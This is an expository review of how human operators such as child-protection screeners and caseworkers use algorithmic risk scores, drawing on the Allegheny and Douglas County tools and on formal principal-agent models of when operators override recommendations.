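# Organisational intent and operators' information needs in automated decision systems

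## The parties to an automated decision and what each needs to know

Public agencies and companies use software to recommend decisions about individual people, such as whether to investigate a family, pay an insurance claim or fund a jobseeker's training. The deploying organisation is the agency or company that chooses the system, defines its purpose and is accountable for its use. For each case, the system produces a recommendation, which can be a score, a category, an alert or a proposed action. An operator, such as a caseworker, nurse or claims reviewer, receives the recommendation and decides whether to act on it. A decision that differs from the recommendation is an override. The decision subject is the person the decision is about.

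Deploying organisations usually publish their goals for a system and say that a member of staff makes the final decision. Their stated intent consists of those goals and what they say about the operator's freedom to disagree with the system. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) notes that regulators increasingly require human oversight, meaning arrangements by which people monitor an automated system and can correct or stop it. To carry out the stated intent, operators need to know what it is, understand the case and have enough time. Decisions sometimes depart from that intent because the operator lacked information, and sometimes for other reasons. These causes are hard to tell apart because they can look the same in the records.

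### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is worth following in detail because it has published its rules, several evaluations and some of its own mistakes. In August 2016 its Department of Human Services gave the staff who answer calls about suspected child maltreatment a risk score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The county must investigate reports of abuse, but it may investigate or dismiss reports of a risk of harm, which it classes as general protective services (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The score is meant to inform that choice. General protective services reports made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

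A call screener takes down the allegation, checks it against official records and generates the score with a click. This typically takes 30 to 60 minutes. The tool draws on the county's data warehouse, which includes child welfare, jail and juvenile probation records. It gives every child on the report a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees the highest score.

Accounts differ on who then decides. In the county's 2019 account, the screener recommends and a supervisor decides. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the screener as deciding, with a supervisor's approval needed only to dismiss a call in the top band. In both accounts the operator is two people with different information, since the supervisor works partly from what the screener passes on.

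The first version of the tool predicted whether a court would place the child outside the home within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that they dropped the prediction of repeat reports because high scores could come from custody disputes, with frequent calls about the same issue, and because screeners were increasingly less likely to think the calls behind high scores warranted investigation. Version 2, which went into use in November 2018, estimates only the chance of a court-ordered removal within two years. Given one child whom a court later removed and one whom it did not, the model ranks the removed child higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

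The county uses removal as a proxy for serious abuse and neglect, which it cannot observe directly. *AI Mismatches* (2025) adds that hotline staff concentrate instead on whether the child is safe now. The county's current web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A screener who took this literally would mistake a forecast of a court's decision for a forecast of injury. The score is somewhat associated with injury, however. When Vaithianathan and colleagues matched scores to hospital records, the odds of an injury visit were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports (1.41 times among Black children, 1.89 among the rest).

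### Full discretion, and the defaults

The county has changed its rules for very high and very low scores over the years. The table draws on the two 2019 documents and a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

| Period | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal score of 18 or more: "mandatory" investigation, which a supervisor can override | No rule |
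| From November 2018 | Score above 17 and a child under 16: default is to investigate; dismissal needs written justification | Score below 11 and every child 12 or older: default is to dismiss |
| As of April 2024 | Score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16: default is to investigate | Score of 1 to 12 and every child 7 or older: default is to dismiss |

When a score falls outside these bands, the screener sees the score, which version 2 placed on a bar running from green to red. When it falls inside them, the screen shows the label "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead. According to the 2019 figures, the high-risk protocol applied to 24 percent of reports and the low-risk protocol to 4 percent.

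The county has been inconsistent about what staff may do with this information. Its 2019 answers give supervisors "full discretion over call screening decisions, regardless of generated AFST scores". The methodology report from the same month uses "full discretion" only for the 72 percent of reports outside the protocols. An earlier version of the county's web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still online in April 2026, states that allegations with the highest scores "must be investigated". Practice has been closer to the first statement. Between December 2016 and November 2018 the county investigated 61 percent of the reports labelled "mandatory", and in 2024 it wrote that supervisors regularly override the defaults.

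The tool still appears to be in use. *AI Mismatches* described it as in use in February 2025, and the county's page describes it in the present tense in 2026. The thresholds may have changed since April 2024.

### Six information needs

An operator needs six kinds of knowledge to decide as the organisation intends, and training can provide one kind without the others.

- The case. Records lag behind events. Screeners told the county's evaluators that the score could not allow for a family whose situation was improving because it was already receiving services, so somebody has to find that out during the call.
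- The system: what the recommendation predicts, and from what. In a survey of February 2017, 94 percent of screeners said they understood what the score predicts and how to use it. Yet Anna Kawakami and colleagues, whose 2022 interviews Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises, found that screeners did not know which data went into the score or how the tool weighted them. Staff resorted to rerunning it with slightly different entries to work this out. The survey asked people to grade their own understanding, which may be most of the difference.
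- The intent, and in particular how to trade one goal against another. The county's 2024 summary lists three objectives: to miss fewer dangers, to make fewer intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely, and to use data more consistently. On a borderline call the first two pull in opposite directions. The older web page speaks of a "singular goal of improving child safety", which would settle many borderline calls in favour of investigating.
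- The permitted overrides: who may disagree, on what grounds and at what cost. A supervisor who had read only "must be investigated" would think she had no override at all.
- The overall pattern of decisions. Before the tool, staff were dismissing 27 percent of the highest-risk reports and investigating 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. The county learned this from an analysis of thousands of reports. Nobody handling calls one at a time could have seen it.
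- Past outcomes. A screener who dismisses a high-scoring call and never hears of the family again cannot tell good judgement from luck. In April 2024 the county listed tailored feedback on overrides among its future tasks, which suggests that screeners were not getting it then.

### Two older accounts of the same gap

Scholars were studying the gap between official policy and what staff do long before software was involved. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy through their decisions on individual cases. They have discretion, meaning room to decide a case on its circumstances instead of by a fixed rule. They also have too many cases and too little time, so they develop routines for coping and deal with citizens through those routines.

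Something very similar happened in Allegheny County in late 2017. The county's Department of Human Services says that turnover, medical leave and a rise in calls left the screeners short-handed, so they stopped following the full procedure. Before running the score, they sorted incoming reports into serious, possibly serious and likely not serious. Some reports in the last group turned out to be high-risk when someone finally scored them, sometimes a week or two later. Frontline managers had not reported the change, nobody was monitoring for it, and the county admits it was lucky to notice.

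Economists would call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf, and the agent has different information or interests. In the 2017 episode, the screeners knew about the piles and the leadership did not. With automated recommendations, the organisation also has much information that the operator never sees, such as the model's weights and evaluation results. Tschiatschek and colleagues place their work in this tradition and call the two parties the strategic and the practical decision-maker. An investigator using this approach would examine information and interests, instead of starting with workload as she would under Lipsky's account.

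### Telling the causes of departure apart

One has to recognise a departure from the stated intent before asking why it happened, and an override is not in itself a departure. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the risk score is only one relevant factor and that the county does not expect staff to follow it every time. A supervisor can also depart from the intent by accepting a default that she would have rejected if she had looked into the case. The override rate alone therefore shows little about how often decisions depart from the intent.

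The county was troubled that staff often dismissed reports covered by the high-risk rule. In 2019 it explained that many of the children were older and the allegations did not feel to staff like abuse or neglect. The model was responding to the families' long history with child protection. This pattern could have three different causes.

The screeners may not have known about hospital data suggesting that these children face a raised risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. If so, telling them about the data should change what they do, even if everything else stays the same. The clearest test would be to give the information to some screeners and withhold it from others who work under the same rules and with the same caseload.

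The cause may instead be an operating constraint, a condition of the work that limits the choice in practice, such as a caseload, a time limit, a target, a sign-off rule or a penalty for overriding. In that case, decisions change with the conditions while the operator's knowledge stays the same. Constraints need not push towards dismissal. A supervisor must justify in writing a decision not to investigate a high-risk report, so time pressure favours investigating. Some of the screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed described pressure to follow the score and reluctance to do the extra work of disagreeing. In 2019 between 4 and 15 screeners were on duty, depending on the day and hour, so one could check whether overrides become rarer on thinly staffed shifts. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) estimates that federal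 benefit cuts could raise neglect-related reports by 20 to 30 percent within a year and overwhelm existing caseworkers. If overrides then fell with no change in the tool or the training, workload would be the most obvious explanation, though the mix of families would also have changed.

The remaining cause is a difference in values. A screener may know the hospital figures, have the time, and still think that a child protection investigator is the wrong person to send to a troubled fifteen-year-old. Neither more information nor a lighter caseload would change her mind. Her decisions would lean the same way month after month, and if she felt safe to say so, she would object to the goal itself. The county partly agreed, writing that it should consider steering these young people out of the child welfare system and towards support that suited them better.

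Recent evidence counts somewhat against values as the main cause. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they complained that the algorithm relied too heavily on historical data and lacked context. These are objections to the score as evidence, and Wildeman found no principled resistance to algorithmic tools, though caseworkers may not voice such resistance in front of colleagues.

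Automation bias overlaps with these causes. It is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to overlook what the system overlooks, without enough independent checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who studied it using a fault in the Allegheny scores, separate errors of omission from errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a screener passes over a frightening detail because the score is low. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a screener sends an investigator because the score is high, even though the caller's own account explains it away. In both cases the operator had the information and did not use it, so supplying more would not obviously help. Time pressure appears to make automation bias worse, so a constraint can produce behaviour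 that looks like ignorance to an observer.

The stated intent may also never have been the organisation's actual aim. An agency might promise discretion to reassure the public while wanting its staff to follow the score. To find this out, one would have to look at what the organisation measures and corrects, and above all at how it reacts when well-informed staff use the promised discretion, because nothing about the operators would reveal it.

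By that test, the Allegheny evidence is mixed. The county reported in 2019 that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence" with the model and that it was considering "a stronger approach". By 2024 it had widened the low-risk default to cover families with children as young as seven. It would have had little reason to do either if it didn't care whether staff agreed with the score. But it had chosen defaults over a firm mandate because it was concerned that the score would have too much power, and its supervisors kept overriding the defaults. The county probably meant it when it said that it wanted staff both to miss fewer high-risk children and to stay free to disagree with the score, but it never told them how much of one aim to give up for the other.

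## Formal models of an organisation and an operator with different aims or information

Anyone who builds a formal model has to decide how many needless investigations are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger, a rate that Allegheny's screeners did not have. The modeller assigns a numerical value to each goal, states what the organisation and the operator each know, and works out what follows. Most of the numbers below are invented, so the results show what can happen under the stated conditions, not how often it happens.

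### From a jobseeker's record to an outcome

Tschiatschek and colleagues take public employment services as their example. A jobseeker has a state, meaning everything about her that matters, and the algorithm receives only part of it as features, such as her age, gender and care duties. The algorithm uses these features to predict, for example, her chance of finding work within three months, and uses the prediction to recommend a treatment, such as paying for a course. A caseworker reviews the recommendation and decides which treatment to apply. The applied treatment and the jobseeker's present state together determine the outcome, which is her state in the next period.

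The caseworker also learns things that are not among the algorithm's features, such as how the jobseeker comes across in person. She may deliberately use this knowledge to correct the algorithm, or it may feed a prejudice she is unaware of.

The organisation's job in the model is to choose the algorithm. It gives each candidate A a value:

F(A) = g(A) + Σ wₘρₘ(A)

Here g(A) is the main objective, for example how accurately the algorithm predicts who will find work. Each ρₘ(A) is a statistic about society the organisation cares about, such as the change in unemployment among women, and the weight wₘ is how much the organisation cares about that statistic.

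Better knowledge of a case does not tell an operator how the organisation weighs its aims. In an example with invented numbers, two jobseekers are candidates for one course place. The course would raise Anna's chance of a job from 50% to 70% and Ben's from 20% to 30%. An organisation that wants as many people in work as possible would send Anna, while one that puts enough weight on people far from the labour market would send Ben. A caseworker who could foresee both gains perfectly would still not know whom to send without knowing the organisation's priorities.

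### Choosing an algorithm without counting the operator

Tschiatschek and colleagues call it straightforward that an organisation has no control over the result if operators may choose any treatment they like. They also observe that, even when operators may change at most a fraction ε of the recommendations, an organisation can choose the wrong algorithm if it compares the candidates without considering what operators will do with them.

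They prove this by constructing a case in which the organisation cares only about accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithm A1 is right 85% of the time and that its mistakes depend on facts the operator cannot see either. A2 is right 82% of the time, but its mistakes concern people whose circumstances have just changed, which a caseworker can find out in a short conversation. She is allowed to change 5% of the decisions and uses all of these changes to correct A2's mistakes. A2 and the caseworker together are then right 87% of the time, while A1 stays at 85%. An organisation that compared only the algorithms' accuracy on test data would buy A1, and its decisions would be two percentage points less accurate than with A2 and the caseworker.

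Since an organisation rarely knows how its operators will behave, the authors suggest a cautious rule:

A* = arg max over A of [ min over π in Π(A) of F(π) ]

Π(A) is the set of all the ways operators could make decisions when they work with algorithm A. For each algorithm, the organisation works out the worst result its operators could produce, then chooses the algorithm whose worst result is best.

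In the illustration, this rule still leads to A1. At worst, the operator uses her 5% to turn right decisions into wrong ones, which leaves 80% of decisions right with A1 and 77% with A2. If the organisation is sure that she never makes things worse, the worst case is that she changes nothing, and the figures are 85% and 82%. Because the rule considers only the worst case, it ignores the errors a good operator would correct. To choose A2, the organisation must have reason to expect her to correct A2's errors in more than 3% of decisions, and it can only learn that by watching operators work.

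### Four things to explain

The paper then lists the items that the organisation and the operator would need explained, labelled E1 to E4. E1 is the prediction and E2 is the recommendation. Most existing tools for explaining algorithms deal with these two, for instance by showing how much each feature contributed to a score.

E3 is the treatment that people actually receive after an operator is involved. The organisation needs to understand how its operators behave, and they need to understand its values. E4 adds the expected change in society. Decisions that each look right may contribute to a feedback loop that works against the goal in the long run, and explaining this requires an uncertain forecast.

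One proposal in the paper's appendix, which would be easy to try, is to show the operator example cases in which the organisation would want her to depart from the recommendation. An Allegheny screener looking at a high score might see an earlier high-scoring call that the county was content to dismiss, and why. That would give her some information about the county's weights and her permission to override. Experiments can test whether explanations of any kind change what people do.

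### A simulation with no people in it

Tschiatschek and colleagues simulated how far operators could shift results away from an organisation's values. They used the Boston housing data, a public benchmark with 506 samples and 13 features, partly because most public employment datasets have no information on individuals. The algorithm had to predict whether house values were above or below the median. They treated two features as sensitive, the proportion of Black residents and the property-tax rate, and penalised the algorithm when the samples it selected differed from the average on either, with weights of 0.5 and 0.25. A differently weighted classifier or a correction rule took the place of a human operator.

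They first asked which other weights would have produced nearly the same decisions, differing in at most 1% of cases, and found a wide range. They conclude that even a small allowance for overrides transfers power over values to the operator. That seems too strong. One per cent of 506 is about five decisions, and if very different weights lead to the same 501 others, the weights matter little within that range. The result does show how hard it is to infer somebody's values from her decisions, which counts against the paper's suggestion that organisations could do so and compare operators' values with the intended ones.

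Next they corrected randomly chosen decisions to match the true answer and averaged the effect over 1,000 runs. The more decisions they corrected, the worse the results became on the two sensitive features, though the same number of corrections could have quite different effects. They attributed the decline to bias in the data, but it was almost inevitable, because the algorithm had given up some accuracy for fairness and the corrections reversed that trade. The result is still a useful warning that an operator who gets each case right can undo a goal she was never told about.

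Last, they split the samples into two groups by the first sensitive feature, as if different operators served different populations. They then compared the penalties of three strategies on the held-out fifth of the data, where a lower penalty is better.

| Strategy in Tschiatschek and colleagues' simulation | Penalty, proportion of Black residents | Penalty, property-tax rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
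| Organisation's objective, optimised over everyone | 6.65 ± 0.58 | 3.40 ± 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Operators correct some decisions to the true answer | 7.99 ± 0.56 | 3.56 ± 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Organisation's objective, optimised within each group | 5.94 ± 0.53 | 3.88 ± 0.29 | 0.48 |

The paper presents this as evidence that local decisions damage the overall goal, but the table is too weak to support that claim. Guessing would be right about half the time on a median split, so all three strategies perform near chance and two of them fall below it. Assuming the results are independent, neither local strategy differs from the global one by as much as two standard errors (the figures after ±) on either penalty. Optimising within each group gives a lower penalty than the global strategy on the first feature and is slightly more accurate. If the weights of 0.5 and 0.25 also apply here, its combined penalty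 is lower too, at about 3.9 against 4.2. These differences are probably noise, but they are in the opposite direction from the claim.

### Two even-handed districts

The argument about local decisions holds without the simulation. Many measures of fairness depend on the whole population, which combines the populations that individual operators serve. Each operator can therefore treat her own caseload well while the combined decisions are unfair by those measures. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

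| District | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| South | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Both | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Each district treats women and men alike, but women are more than twice as likely as men to be selected overall. The operator in North could check all her own files and find nothing wrong. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest showing operators running statistics on everyone's decisions, with advice on how to use them.

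Here the operators would see the problem in the statistics but could do little about it. Suppose North has money for 50 places and South for 10. The only way to reach equal overall rates for men and women is for North to select all 20 of its men and 30 of its 80 women, and for South to select 10 men and no women. Both offices would then be treating the men and women in their own districts very unequally. If the organisation gave each district 30 places instead, both could select 30% of each group and the overall rates would match. Whoever sets the budgets therefore needs the overall statistics at least as much as the operators do. Whether the gap is a fault also depends on the organisation's stated intent. If jobs are much scarcer in North, the organisation may want most of the places there.

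### When disagreeing has a price

An operator can know and share the organisation's goals, understand the system, and still decide differently from what the organisation wants. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models an operator who differs from the organisation only in that she incurs a personal penalty when she goes against a recommendation.

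The child-protection hotline can again serve as an illustration, with invented losses of 10 for a missed harm and 2 for a needless investigation. If the probability of harm is p, the expected loss is 10p from dismissing the report and 2(1 − p) from investigating it. These are equal at p = 1/6, so the operator should investigate when p is higher and dismiss the report when it is lower.

Now the system recommends investigating, and the operator incurs a penalty of 1 for rejecting the recommendation, perhaps in time spent writing a justification. Her expected loss from dismissing the case becomes 10p + 1, and her threshold falls to 1/12. She investigates a family with a 10% probability of harm, although the organisation would prefer her not to. If the penalty is 2, the threshold falls to zero, and she investigates unless she is certain that the child is safe. If the penalty is above 2, she investigates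 even then. In general, for a penalty of d, the threshold is (2 − d)/12 or zero, whichever is greater. Once d reaches 2, telling her more about the family, the system or the county's aims would achieve nothing.

That version, with a flat cost for every rejection, extends the paper's main model, in which the operator is penalised only if her override turns out badly, as when a child whose case she dismissed comes to harm. An extra penalty of 12 for that event also lowers her threshold to 1/12, since 2/(2 + 10 + 12) = 1/12. However, no penalty of this kind, however large, lowers the threshold to zero. An operator who is sure of her judgement can still disagree, because she does not expect to be penalised. Paperwork and blame may therefore have similar effects when they are moderate but quite different effects when they are large. Allegheny's requirement of a written justification is a flat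 cost. Supervisors there override regularly, so on this model the cost must usually be too small to force them to comply.

McLaughlin and Spiess give reasons to expect blame to fall unevenly. A judge who releases a defendant against advice may be in trouble if the defendant reoffends, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have caused no harm. The pressure may also come from the operator herself. If she treats the recommendation as the default and minds a loss twice as much as she values an equal gain, the model gives a threshold of 1/11 with the costs above, even if no manager has threatened her.

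A recommendation can even be worse than none. Suppose a screener working alone handles 100 calls, catches all 10 dangerous ones and opens 5 needless investigations, which cost 2 each, or 10 in total. If a crude system then flags 40 calls, 32 of them harmless, and she cannot risk rejecting any of the flags, the 32 needless investigations alone cost 64.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the system give somewhat fewer of the recommendations that carry a penalty if rejected, and no recommendation in doubtful cases. The operator then decides on her own evidence, without a penalty. If she faces no penalty when the system gives no recommendation, they prove that some policy of this kind does at least as well as the operator alone and as the algorithm alone. Where the system produces a score instead of a yes or no, withholding the middle scores can improve decisions even though it destroys information,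 because a middling score reveals little and the advice it implies may distort the operator's decision a lot.

Allegheny does the reverse and hides the extreme scores behind a protocol label. Hiding the mid-range scores might change little, since Wildeman found that caseworkers ignored them anyway.

The remedy depends on the operator sharing the organisation's goals and knowing what it means when the system gives no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if she was already too reluctant to investigate, a penalty for rejecting "investigate" might improve her decisions. The penalty would then be influencing her in a way that the stated promise of discretion was supposed to rule out.

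### Designing for people who comply some of the time

In later work, McLaughlin and Spiess no longer assume a particular reason for compliance. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024) assumes only that a recommendation never moves an operator's decision in the opposite direction. A recommendation therefore changes a decision only when the operator follows it and would otherwise have decided differently. An algorithm built to be as accurate as possible over all cases is partly optimised for cases in which the operator will ignore it.

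An online hiring game tested the idea with 1,083 participants, each of whom judged 25 fictitious applicants. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. A perfect reasoner who knew only the role, or only the personality type, would get 76% of decisions right.

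The most accurate algorithm recommended hiring every type except A. Another version left engineers out of the calculation, on the assumption that participants would hire them whatever it recommended. This changed only the recommendation for type E, from "hire" to "don't hire". The altered algorithm would have made worse decisions on its own, because it would have rejected good engineers, but participants made better decisions with it. They were right 69.5% of the time without help, 76.2% with the accurate algorithm, and 81.6% with the altered one. A more elaborate version, which also gave no recommendation for two of the types, was the best in theory. Participants using it were right 80.1% of the time, statistically no different from the result with the simpler altered version.

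Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) reach a related theoretical result in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, for systems that narrow down a list from which a person then chooses. People can gain more from an algorithm whose preferences differ from theirs than from one whose preferences match, provided the former makes different mistakes.

A system designed for selective compliance needs operators who know what information it leaves out. The conditions of the hiring game favoured the theory, because participants were told exactly what information the algorithm had, faced no penalty for disagreeing with it, and had a sure way of recognising when to ignore it. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations got at least one question wrong about how their algorithm worked. The better designs had a larger advantage among those who had understood, and the results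 for the rest were too noisy to show whether the designs helped.

For real organisations, McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning from the mistakes that staff make unaided. With the hotline figures above, the system would recommend investigating a type of report if more than one in six of those that staff had dismissed turned out to involve harm. It would recommend dismissal if more than five in six of the staff's investigations of that type had been needless, and otherwise it would make no recommendation. Here it is the organisation that needs to know past outcomes, including what would have happened to investigated families without an investigation, which case files do not record.

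The method is safe only if operators are at least as willing to comply in cases they would have got wrong as in cases they would have got right. That condition fails when operators confidently make the same mistake. If Allegheny's staff were wrong to dismiss so many high-scoring reports about older children, they may have resisted the score in the cases where they most needed it.

### Whether the operator should decide at all

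*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an organisation that chooses, case by case, whether to use the score to make the decision itself or to delegate it to an operator. The operator has her own evidence, but her aims may differ from the organisation's. Xu's example is an Allegheny social worker who investigates too little because investigating takes effort.

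With the same illustrative costs of 10 and 2, the organisation wants an investigation when the probability is above 1/6, or about 17%. If each investigation also costs the operator 1.6 in effort, she investigates only above 30%, so the two disagree between 17% and 30%. Xu proves that handing over the case strictly helps only if the operator's evidence could put the probability below this range or above it, depending on what she finds. Otherwise, her evidence either never changes the decision or changes it in a way the organisation would reject.

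A better-informed operator can therefore do more damage. In the illustration below, the score implies a 35% probability of harm, and the operator's own evidence is equally likely to be reassuring or worrying.

| Operator's evidence | Probability if reassuring | Probability if worrying | What she does | Average cost to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 32% | 38% | Always investigates | 1.30 |
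| Moderate | 20% | 50% | Dismisses if reassured | 1.50 |
| Strong | 5% | 65% | Dismisses if reassured | 0.60 |

With moderate evidence, the operator learns just enough to decide against investigations that the organisation would want. An organisation that acted on the score alone would investigate every time, at a cost of 1.30, so involving her leaves it worse off. Better-informed operators can hurt the organisation if a rule requires a person to decide every case, but never if the organisation is free to decide such cases itself. Xu interprets legal demands for human oversight as such a rule, which is stricter than many forms of oversight need to be.

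This complicates the case for meeting operators' information needs. More facts about a family help when the operator shares the organisation's priorities, but may otherwise give her reasons to follow her own.

A more accurate algorithm can make outcomes worse in much the same way. Suppose reports have a 10% probability of harm and the operator has no system. A worrying sign appears in 80% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the harmless ones. When the operator sees it, the probability rises to 31%, just above her threshold, and she investigates. Now suppose a system correctly divides these reports into two equal groups, with probabilities of 6% and 14%. In the 6% group, the same sign raises the probability only to 20%, so she dismisses reports that the organisation would have investigated. The expected cost of 100 reports rises from 56 to about 61 because the low scores lead her not to act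 on her own good evidence.

Xu's solution is an algorithm that is as informative as possible in one direction and deliberately vague in the other. For the hotline, low scores would be too vague to reassure a reluctant investigator. The organisation would steer its staff by keeping them less informed, and Xu recognises that people who noticed might stop trusting the system. Misaligned preferences may also explain, as Xu suggests, why people assisted by algorithms so often do worse than researchers expect, but McLaughlin and Spiess get similarly poor results from operators whose only problem is the penalty for disagreeing with the algorithm.

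The formal model in *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) also supports keeping human discretion. In the model, a decision-maker depends on reports from a better-informed party. The arrangement that does best in the worst case commits most decisions to a fixed rule and leaves the rest to discretion, which helps keep the reports informative enough for the rule to work.

### One decision, several explanations

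In Xu's model everyone knows the operator's threshold. A real organisation sees only her decisions, which may not reveal their cause. Under the invented costs, any one of four causes could lead an operator whose system recommends investigating to do so whenever the true probability is above 1/12, and all four would produce exactly the same record. She may face a flat cost of 1 for rejecting the recommendation. She may expect an extra penalty of 12 if she dismisses a report and harm follows. She may believe that a missed harm costs 22, not 10. Or she may misread the score and think every probability is twice what it is.

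Operators who behave alike for different reasons would respond differently to the same change. Abolishing the written justification would affect only the operator who was avoiding paperwork. A promise not to punish honest mistakes would affect the one who feared blame, and a better explanation of the score would affect the one who had misread it. None of these changes would affect the operator who considers missed harms worse than the organisation does. For anyone studying a real agency, the main use of these models is to work out such predictions in advance.

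The formal models cannot show how large these effects are in practice. None of these papers estimated a threshold or a penalty from an agency's files, and actual override rates have to come from records of deployed systems. The models also assume that the operator receives each recommendation, considers it and decides. In 2017, Allegheny's short-handed screeners sorted calls into piles before running the score at all, which no choice of weights or penalties in these models would have predicted.

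Most of the models also measure success by the organisation's own aims. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), on what a system should bring to a decision-maker's attention, goes further and assumes in its main model that designer and decision-maker want the same thing. But *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) applies principal-agent theory to the relationship between the organisation and the public. Organisations bear the costs of good decisions and of disclosure, while many of the benefits go to others, so organisations may invest too little in both. An override that lowers F(A) could therefore be what the public would have wanted.

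## Interviews and observation of operators at work

In the formal models, an operator reads the recommendation, weighs it against her own evidence and decides. A few researchers have recorded or observed operators doing this at work, and others have interviewed them afterwards. Recordings are rare, but they are better evidence than interviews because people do not always know why they made a decision.

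Douglas County, Colorado, let Wildeman and three co-authors videotape meetings in which teams of child protection workers review reports of suspected maltreatment and decide which to investigate. The county had recently introduced a risk score that, like Allegheny's, runs from 1 to 20 and predicts removal from the home within two years. It chose at random which teams would see the score. The researchers obtained 41 usable recordings covering 207 reports, only some of which came with a score.

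### What the Douglas County teams did with a score

A team first read the family's history and then the new report, discussed it and reached a provisional decision. It looked at the score only after that, although the county had told staff to factor the score into the final decision. The process took about 12 minutes per report on average, including about three minutes of discussion before the team looked at the score.

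When a score matched the team's judgement, the staff remarked on it and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. Scores near the middle of the scale frustrated people. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another thought such scores useless. When a score clearly contradicted the team's judgement, the staff looked for faults in it.

Only two decisions changed, both from dismissing a report to investigating it. In one case, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider cuts whose cause nobody could establish. In the other, the team had been content to dismiss an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, one caseworker said she was uncomfortable dismissing it, and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open case.

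The faults staff found in the score were often real. As the county had explained in training, the score takes no account of the allegation in the new report. It also cannot reflect whether the caller is trustworthy, or whether a child has just moved in with a new step-parent. But these limitations apply to every score, and the teams raised them only when they disagreed with one. Wildeman calls this rationalising. Lack of time may also explain some of it, since staff with 12 minutes per family are unlikely to check a score that confirms what they already think. Either way, the score could rarely change the team's first opinion.

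The researchers also tested statistically whether decisions followed the scores and found no significant association. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the published coefficient and standard error are consistent with the odds of an investigation being about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1, or much lower. An association would not have proved influence either, because the teams and the tool both drew on the family's history. The transcripts are more convincing than the regression, but they come from one county in the early days of its tool, and the staff knew that researchers would watch them. Other places may differ. In Northampton County, supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, according to *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026).

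### What staff know about the system

Douglas County gave all its caseworkers three hours of compulsory training on the tool. Usually one person in the room could explain what the scores meant. Others admitted they had not read the training materials or did not know which records the tool used.

The teams had the parents' court records in front of them and mistakenly expected a criminal history to raise the score. The tool used child welfare and public benefit records, but no criminal records. One caseworker thought a score was low because the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, which the tool could not have counted. The mistake would be more serious if a team dismissed a high score because the parents' convictions were old. Something else must have raised the score, and the team would not look for it.

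In Denmark, the national labour market agency predicts which newly unemployed people risk staying out of work for a long time. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, describe an autumn 2019 workshop with about 35 caseworkers from several public services, and follow-up interviews with five job placement specialists. Caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction, and its value was unclear both to them and to the unemployed. A better explanation of the model would probably not have made that value clear, because a caseworker could understand how the agency had arrived at a high risk and still not know what to do differently for the unemployed person.

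Hospital staff asked for information more specific to the individual case. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people at their workplaces in the United States for about an hour and a half each: six clinicians, five bank employees, and five people whose work involved scheduling, hiring, marketing or supply chains. All had used their system for at least three months and demonstrated it during the interview. One of the two radiologists wanted the software that looks for bleeding to warn him when a scan was of a kind it handled badly, for example because of slice thickness or angle. General training cannot replace this warning, because it depends on the individual scan.

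The same radiologist pointed out that the software showed everybody the same thing. Experienced doctors wanted a brief signal to confirm or challenge their own reading, while trainees needed the reasoning set out so that they could learn from it. One physician said that the tools had been too opaque to help her during training, and that she had learned to use them only after developing her own judgement by other means. If such differences are common, even operators in the same department need different explanations of the system.

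### Facts that the system has no room for

Many of the staff's complaints were that they knew something important about a case but had no way to enter it into the system. Two of the bank employees whom Lee and colleagues interviewed described applicants who had gone bankrupt after a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster. The employees thought that the automated underwriting system had misjudged these people, but they had little opportunity to record the circumstances or change the result.

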